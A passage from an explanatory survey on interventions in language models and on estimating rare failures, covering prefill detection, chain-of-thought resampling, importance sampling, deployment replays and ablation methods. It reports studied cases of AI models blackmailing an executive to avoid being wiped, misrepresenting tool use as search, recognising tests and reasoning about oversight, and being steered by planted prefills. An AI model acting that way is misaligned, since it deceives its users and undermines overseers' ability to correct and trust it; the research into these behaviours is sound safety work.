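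If the model conditions on its own choice, the weight for machine 3 is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each of the other four machines is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is the best is then 0.03/0.09, or one third. Counting the choice as evidence had raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss lowered it only to one third. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out. The weights become 0.05 for machine 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, and the probability falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%.

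| Probability that machine 3 is best | Before choosing | After choosing it | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice treated as evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Choice treated as an intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its choices, one run stayed with a wrong machine for 19 rounds, another mostly chose a wrong machine, and the third found the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds. These six runs only illustrate the problem, which the calculation above explains.

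A chatbot can also mistake its own guesses for evidence. Suppose it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, and its answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next reply. If it treats that answer like a statement from someone who had seen the menu, it will be too confident about cheeseburgers later. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the user's messages reveal the hidden facts, because the model's own words then add almost no information. They also describe a training method that avoids the mistake: the model acts, and an expert then shows what the right action would have been. The expert must be present and know the hidden facts, so recordings of experts are not enough in general.

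### Can models recognise text they did not write?

The argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a chatbot further to produce good answers, and this may teach it to distinguish its own words from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and the researchers measured each model's entropy while it read every model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. A version of Llama without the further training had almost the same entropy on its chat version's answers as on other models' answers.

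The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The lower entropy may arise partly because a model's own words are rarely surprising given its predictions. G. and Lindsey found that activations associated with a surprising token raise entropy. The lower entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model stops using its own words as evidence.

They also tested prefills, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer. A chat model asked to think of a food has usually selected one before it writes a word. When they made its answer begin with "Haggis is", the text that followed had higher entropy than it did after the same opening in response to a request to describe haggis. They conclude that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, although they tested only simple prompts and fairly old models.

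In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently, then planted reasoning in favour of the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 49% of cases. When asked afterwards, it identified the planted text in 35% of cases and never wrongly denied writing its own text. A model can therefore reject planted reasoning without reporting that someone planted it.

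Differences in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while disagreement with their usual preference mainly affected whether they returned to that preference. In another test, software had added hidden formatting tags to the planted messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. An investigator who edits a model's reasoning should check the exact text that reaches the model, including any hidden markup.

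When every input to a language model is fixed, observing those inputs and setting them give the same result. Edits written by an investigator and edits written by a model can therefore give different results only because they contain different text.

### Measuring a sentence by generating the rest again

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. An investigator who deletes a sentence from it can't leave the later sentences in place, because the model wrote them in response to the deleted one. Resampling solves this by having the model write the rest again.

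Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this method on a scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They measured the importance of a sentence Sᵢ in four steps:

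1. Cut the chain just before Sᵢ.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from Sᵢ, as judged by a program that compares sentences.
4. Compare their outcomes with those of continuations that include Sᵢ.

The outcomes fell into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers measured the difference between the two sets of outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome k has probability pₖ without the sentence and qₖ with it, this is

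D = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is zero when the sentence makes no difference. With only two outcomes, a fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to 57% gives a D of about 0.002, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives about 0.18.

The cost is high. A chain of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the outcome hardly changes and the idea looks unimportant even if it was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore search each continuation for a sentence similar to the deleted one. If they find one, they resample from that point, repeating this until the idea stops reappearing or they reach a limit. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate the importance using only continuations in which the idea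 never reappears.

Before this correction, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, but afterwards sentences that planned an action seemed more important than the others. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them gave a D of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting them also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations and don't drive the decision.

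The corrected score has a weakness because it selects continuations by what they later contain. Suppose a planning sentence has no effect, and 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail with or without it. A threat usually follows a plan, so 50 of those 60 state the plan again, compared with 4 of the other 40. If we keep only the continuations without the plan, 10 of the remaining 46 end in blackmail. The rate has fallen from 60% to 22%, even though the planning sentence had no effect. Macar and colleagues rewrite continuations from the point where the idea returned, but their final comparison still uses only those that stayed free of it, which may exaggerate the importance of planning.

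Selection would normally increase a difference, so it is unlikely to explain the tiny scores of the self-preservation sentences. But those scores don't show that the threat of a wipe is irrelevant, because removing a sentence about survival leaves the threat in the emails, and Alex's instructions still include considering its ability to continue pursuing its goals. To test the threat itself, an investigator would have to change the emails so that nobody plans to wipe the system. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive and note that the model's internal computation may differ from its written reasoning.

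### Hand-written edits and selected samples

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of these by hand and took others from another model or from a different chain of thought by the same model. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They call a sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have generated it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

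The off-policy sentences barely changed the final blackmail rate on average. The selected samples had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The researchers also compared the text just before and after each insertion, and repeated the experiment with mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
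|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Selected sample | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored selected samples less than half as often as the others, but changed its immediate plan only slightly more often in response to them. The selected samples' advantage in the final outcome must therefore come mostly from changes of plan that were stronger or lasted longer. In mathematics, the model ignored selected samples most often, and hand-written sentences changed its plan most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to mathematics depend less on context.

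The selected sentences also differ from the hand-written ones in content. A typical hand-written insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could follow almost anything. One selected sample, "However, that's speculative", objected to a far-fetched plan to obtain a passcode through the executive's lover. A model is also more likely to express doubt where it was already close to changing course. The experiment shows that generic edits can underestimate the effect of a change of mind, but it doesn't separate the effect of natural wording from that of a relevant objection.

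### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Resampling can also trace an influence that isn't mentioned in a model's chain of thought. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer with no mention of the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 completions, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

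As Macar and colleagues copied more sentences, the model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often, with no single decisive step. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in contrast to the view that the model picks an answer first and then invents reasons for it.

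Part of the rise would occur without any hint, because all 40 chains ended in the hinted answer, and the first half of a chain usually makes the chain's final answer more likely. The right comparison is with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

In a further study, the researchers took eight of Karvonen and Marks's résumé prompts and grouped similar sentences from thousands of chains of thought. For each group, they estimated how much the chance of an interview changed once the model had written such a sentence. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised it by 7.5 points for one résumé, and a remark that a candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points for another. Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, with a correlation of 0.25. A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the name's effect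 to differences in which sentences appeared. The regression is observational, so it is weaker evidence than the resampling, but both suggest that a name can affect the decision through reasoning that never mentions race.

### Damaged reasoning in mathematics

Macar and colleagues' result raises the question of whether models generally ignore text that doesn't fit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points and made one of seven changes. Some were harmless, such as a paraphrase or a step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false fact or a faulty step. Each model then continued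 each of its altered chains eight times, for about 2.9 million continuations in total.

In most settings, the models recovered and reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Larger models did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. But a correct final answer doesn't mean that the change had no effect. Irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning, because the models added steps to check and correct that text.

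Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. It was meant to preserve the content, but it changed more than intended: the paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues identify as important for recovery. The difference in accuracy may not be due to style alone, because paraphrasing rewrote the whole chain up to that point, while the other edits altered only one step.

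A model solving a mathematics problem can check a false step against the question. The blackmail scenario has no correct answer to return to, so the models' recovery from false steps in mathematics is weak evidence about how planted text would affect a decision.

### Text that resampling will not produce

Resampling works only if the model produces the text of interest often enough to study. If a sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at a given point, 100 samples have only about a 1% chance of containing it. A language model gives every sentence some positive probability, so any sentence would appear with enough samples, but the number needed grows gradually as the text becomes less natural. The outcomes must vary too. Macar and colleagues chose their eight résumé prompts because the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. If it had always given the same answer, their method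 would have had nothing to measure.

A language model in use can receive text that it would almost never write itself. An attacker may plant the start of a harmful answer, a faulty tool may return nonsense, or a safety system may replace part of the model's output with text from another model. To find out how the model responds, an investigator has to write or copy such text and insert it, because text the model would be likely to write doesn't test these cases. This test doesn't measure how often they occur.

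The unfamiliar wording of a planted passage may cause some of the model's response. To check, the investigator can insert a harmless passage from the same source, matched in length and style. If a planted argument for blackmail raises the blackmail rate by 20 points and a planted remark about the weather raises it by 15, at most 5 of the 20 points are clearly due to the argument.

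## Can sampling or searching tell how often a model will fail?

An investigator who plants an argument for blackmail in a model's reasoning can find out whether the model ever acts on it. A company deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often it will fail in use. The company can count the failures in a random sample of the model's use, but serious failures may be so rare that the sample contains none.

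### No failures in 10,000 cases

Suppose a tester draws n = 10,000 queries at random from those a model receives, runs the model once on each and sees no failures. If the failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound is about 3/n after n cases without a failure.

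At 100 million queries a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day, so the sample is compatible with any number from zero to 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million cases without a failure, which is three days of traffic.

The bound also assumes that someone would recognise every failure, which is optimistic for unfamiliar kinds. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that an automated audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that an audit of about 700,000 conversations could rule out only kinds more common than about 0.003%. The simple rule would have given a bound of 0.0004%, about a seventh of that.

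### What a constructed failure establishes

A tester can find failures much faster by searching for them, for example by writing difficult prompts. A single failure proves that the behaviour is possible. If 20% of her prompts cause failures, that rate applies only to the prompts she chose, and a better search would raise it without any change to the model. Paired prompts and resampled reasoning have the same limit, because they measure the effect of a change only on the prompts the investigator picked.

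Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to ever come up in use, and can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of prompt. Evidence from inside the model doesn't supply a failure rate either. Lee and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to anticipate failures from a model's internals, as attention patterns predicted the rule that bracket models followed on new strings, but that would identify risky inputs without showing how often they occur.

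The number of answers sampled per prompt also matters, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Neither figure measures how often the model would fail in use, because all the requests were harmful.

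### Weighting the chosen inputs

Importance sampling turns results on chosen inputs into an estimate for ordinary use. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in use and q(x) for the probability that the tester chooses it. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

Σ p(x) · F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x).

The left-hand side is the failure rate in use. The right-hand side is an average over the tester's inputs, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). She estimates it by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of inputs she ran.

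Suppose she runs 1,000 chosen inputs and 200 of them fail. Each failing input is 1,000 times as likely in her set as in use, so its weight is 0.001. The weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 1,000 inputs gives a failure rate of 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 queries would usually contain no failures.

The method works only if q(x) is positive for every input that occurs in use and causes a failure. If half of the real failures happen in long conversations and the tester writes only short prompts, her estimate will be about half the true rate, however many prompts she runs, and she won't be able to tell from her results. Off-support inputs don't bias the estimate, because they have p(x) = 0 and therefore zero weight. A failure on such an input may still be worth fixing, because the input could become common later.

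Errors in the weights cause proportional errors in the estimated failure rate. If the weights in the example should have been 0.01, the true rate is 0.2%, ten times the estimate. Such errors are easy to make with prompts, because p(x) depends on what people will type, which nobody has a formula for.

Even exact weights can give an unreliable estimate if they vary widely. Suppose one of the 200 failing inputs is ten times as common in use as in the tester's set, so its weight is 10. The total rises from 0.2 to about 10.2, and the estimate rises from 0.02% to about 1%. The estimate then depends mostly on whether that one input was in her set.

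### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown weights by defining the input distribution themselves. They used eight kinds of artificial text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and English words in random order. They drew each token independently, so p(x) was the product of the token probabilities. Their harmless stand-in for failure was a particular token getting the model's highest score.

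They tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One estimated how much each input token raised the target's score and drew tokens with higher estimates more often, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high target score, so it could find tokens that raised the score only in combination. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

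Both were more accurate than the other two methods, which extrapolated from activations or output scores without looking for inputs that produced the target. The better of those two split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning n activations into n² artificial ones. This treats the parts as independent and, like shuffling one column of a table, can create combinations that no real input would produce. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this method tended to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

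To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever no sampled input produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester outside the laboratory wouldn't have those probabilities, so they propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

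They also propose an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages, like estimating a one-in-a-million chance as six successive one-in-ten chances. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat its strongest rival on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates far more, the method that recombined activations could do better because it tended to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm would be worse.

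None of these experiments involved a realistic failure. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but the failures people care about involve long passages or actions. They also describe a case where importance sampling would not work. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input with a given output, although the probability of that output would be easy to calculate.

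### Sampling answers instead of prompts

Importance sampling is easier to apply to a model's answers than to its prompts. For a fixed prompt, the model gives the exact probability of any answer, so the weights can be calculated directly. Angell and colleagues added a vector to each model's activations to create a copy that gave harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

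A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but those answers may be unlike the original model's, which makes the weights vary more. The researchers therefore searched for the best strength. They could also blend the two models' probabilities at each token, which guarantees that the copy can produce anything the original can. With these adjustments, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

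That comparison can't check the smallest estimates. Ten thousand answers are too few to reliably measure probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful answers. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and no experiment has confirmed them. A language model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes also affect the rate.

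Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when other people word the same request differently.

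### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues estimate how much the highest risk from any single query will rise as the number of queries grows. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A sample of 1,000 queries gives a rough idea of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but not of Q(100,000).

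Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the theory implies that −ln Q(n) is approximately a power of n when n is large. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase should again multiply it by two-thirds. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for Q(10,000) and about 1 in 60 for Q(100,000). In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample.

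They tested this with queries that another model had generated about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training and other fine-tuning. They mostly used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of at least 10,000. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries in the sample, not just the riskiest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means off by a factor of ten.

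| Quantity forecast | Riskiest ten queries | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

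Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. They also extrapolate at most about a thousandfold, while the number of queries in a year of use can exceed the number in a test set by a much larger factor. Because the trend depends on only ten queries, an unusual sample can distort it.

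### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also build tests from people's conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues developed it further in 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked real replies, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened.

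OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, when the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the replays. The replays had a smaller error on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, though a developer can't know in advance which kinds those will be.

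The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after its release. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay system. Flaws in that system accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

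Realistic replays are especially hard to make when the model uses tools. An unreleased model shouldn't edit live files or send real messages, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment on internal coding sessions, a third model judged which continuations were real and which were simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services.

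### Realism, coverage and privacy

One reason to use real conversations is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also measured how often it had reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test | Reasoned about oversight |
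|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deceptive or covert behaviour | 99.99% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The labels seemed to depend largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. The model could label a transcript as a test when asked without having noticed it was one beforehand or changed its behaviour. With the mathematics problems, it rarely mentioned oversight. The replays also had an advantage here, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue text that an older one wrote, which it may treat differently from its own.

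Constructed tests are better at covering rare dangers. OpenAI says its replays couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. A tester can instead write a hundred prompts about the situation that worries her, although the results won't show how often that situation arises. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could oversample risky conversations and then correct the rates, a form of importance sampling.

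Privacy also limits coverage. The researchers removed identifying information automatically and used conversations only from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. If a model fails mainly when it reads attachments, these replays would miss the problem however many conversations they included.

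Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed between April 2023 and May 2024. With about 100,000 of these conversations, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. In their comparison, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

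### Why a sample of past use goes out of date

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of situations a model meets as well as on how it behaves in each:

failure rate = Σ P(situation) · P(failure | situation).

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 sessions with tools and once in 100,000 ordinary chats. If tool sessions make up 1% of its use, it fails about 2 times in 100,000 overall. If they grow to 30%, it fails about 31 times in 100,000, although the model hasn't changed. A bound or forecast based on the old mix would be far too low.

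If the old sample includes enough tool sessions, the tester can correct for the new mix by giving them more weight. But if the tool didn't exist when people had those conversations, she has no sessions to reweight and must construct some or wait for people to use the tool. Even without new tools, the old sample can lack relevant conversations if the new model is more capable, because people may start giving it tasks they would never have given its predecessor.

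Sheahan and Carroll's results are consistent with this. Six of their categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, were most relevant to work in which a model acts on its own. WildChat contains little work of that kind, and prediction errors were about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others.

How people use a model can also change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

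## Does the same problem arise when internal activations are set?

Some of the experiments described so far changed a model's internal computations and left the prompt alone. Li and colleagues forced attention heads to spread their attention evenly, and Angell and colleagues added a vector to a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. Both edits were still input interventions if we treat the part of the model that runs after the edit as a smaller model.

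The same problem can arise when internal activations are set. Suppose a network is split after one of its layers, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), where h computes the activation from the input x and g computes the output from that activation. Setting the activation to a vector a means computing g(a). Training constrained g only on the activations that training inputs produced, so elsewhere its output may depend on accidents of training, as the output of f does for inputs far from the data.

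The natural distribution of activations is the distribution of h(X) when X comes from a chosen data distribution, in practice usually a set of test prompts. Its support is as hard to determine as the support of text, so researchers instead ask how far an altered activation lies from a sample of natural ones, and whether the later layers process it differently.

### What to put in a component's place

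Researchers use ablation to test whether a model depends on a component, such as an attention head. They remove the component and measure how much worse the model performs. The later layers still take a vector from the component as input, so the researchers have to supply one. Here A(x) is the component's natural output on input x, and X′ is a random input drawn independently of x.

| Ablation | Replacement | Source of the replacement | Dependence it breaks |
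|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None; the value is arbitrary | All dependence on the input |
| Mean | The average of A(X′) | An average over natural outputs | All dependence on the input |
| Resample | A(X′) | The component's own natural distribution | All dependence on the input |
| Counterfactual | A(x*), where x* is x with one detail changed | A natural output for a similar input | Dependence on the changed detail |
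| Optimal | The constant that harms the model least | A search over all vectors | All dependence on the input |

Suppose a component outputs 5 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 7 when it is plural, each half the time. Zero ablation replaces this output with 0 and mean ablation replaces it with 6, values the component never produces. Resampling replaces it with 5 or 7, but half the time the new value contradicts what the other components encode about the sentence, just as shuffling one column of a table can produce rows whose values contradict each other. Counterfactual ablation might change "key" to "keys" in the prompt and copy the component's output from that run. The new value then contradicts the original subject but fits the rest of the sentence.

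*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on groups of components that perform a task together, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation by writing the output as A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean and δ(x) is the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). In the example, μ is 6 and δ(x) is −1 or 1, so most of what zero ablation removes is the same for every sentence.

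If the mean activation μ is close to zero, the two methods do nearly the same thing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two sets of reductions was at least 0.988 in five language models with mean activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero.

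### How the choice changes a component's importance

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model. The first, deletion, removes information that the component carried about the input, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. The second, spoofing, adds false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

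They therefore proposed replacing the component's output with the constant a that minimises

E[loss(f(X with A set to a), f(X))],

which they find by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm on average. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The first column of figures gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each method, for the median component. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

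| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Zero ablation thus made the median component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Lost information can't explain the excess, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, though they acknowledge that the optimal constant may still cause some spoofing. The search for that constant also covers vectors that the component never produces, so a low loss doesn't show that the replacement is natural. Counterfactual ablation keeps more of the natural dependences, but it requires a suitable partner prompt for every prompt, and for many tasks nobody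 knows how to write one.

Zero ablation can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test that keeps only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaces all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled. Some of the discarded components normally lower the score of the model's answer, so setting them to zero can raise that score above its level in the intact model.

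### How far interventions move activations

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component, while activation patching tests what information an activation carries by copying it from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he". A researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "queen" in place of "king", saves the activation at "queen", and inserts it at "king" in the original run. If the model now continues with "she", the activation probably carried the gender. The inserted activation comes from a real sentence, but the activations at the other words still come from the sentence about the king.

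Researchers often patch only some of an activation's coordinates, which can create a vector that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates is always safe only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

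Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the activation to swap between two runs so that the answer changes as a proposed explanation predicts. The researchers calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They add that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

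Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour, can involve much larger changes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied one task in each of two models. Their steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the two conditions, and produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect. Vectors of natural length had little effect. Steering can therefore produce the desired answer without recreating the activation that normally leads to it.

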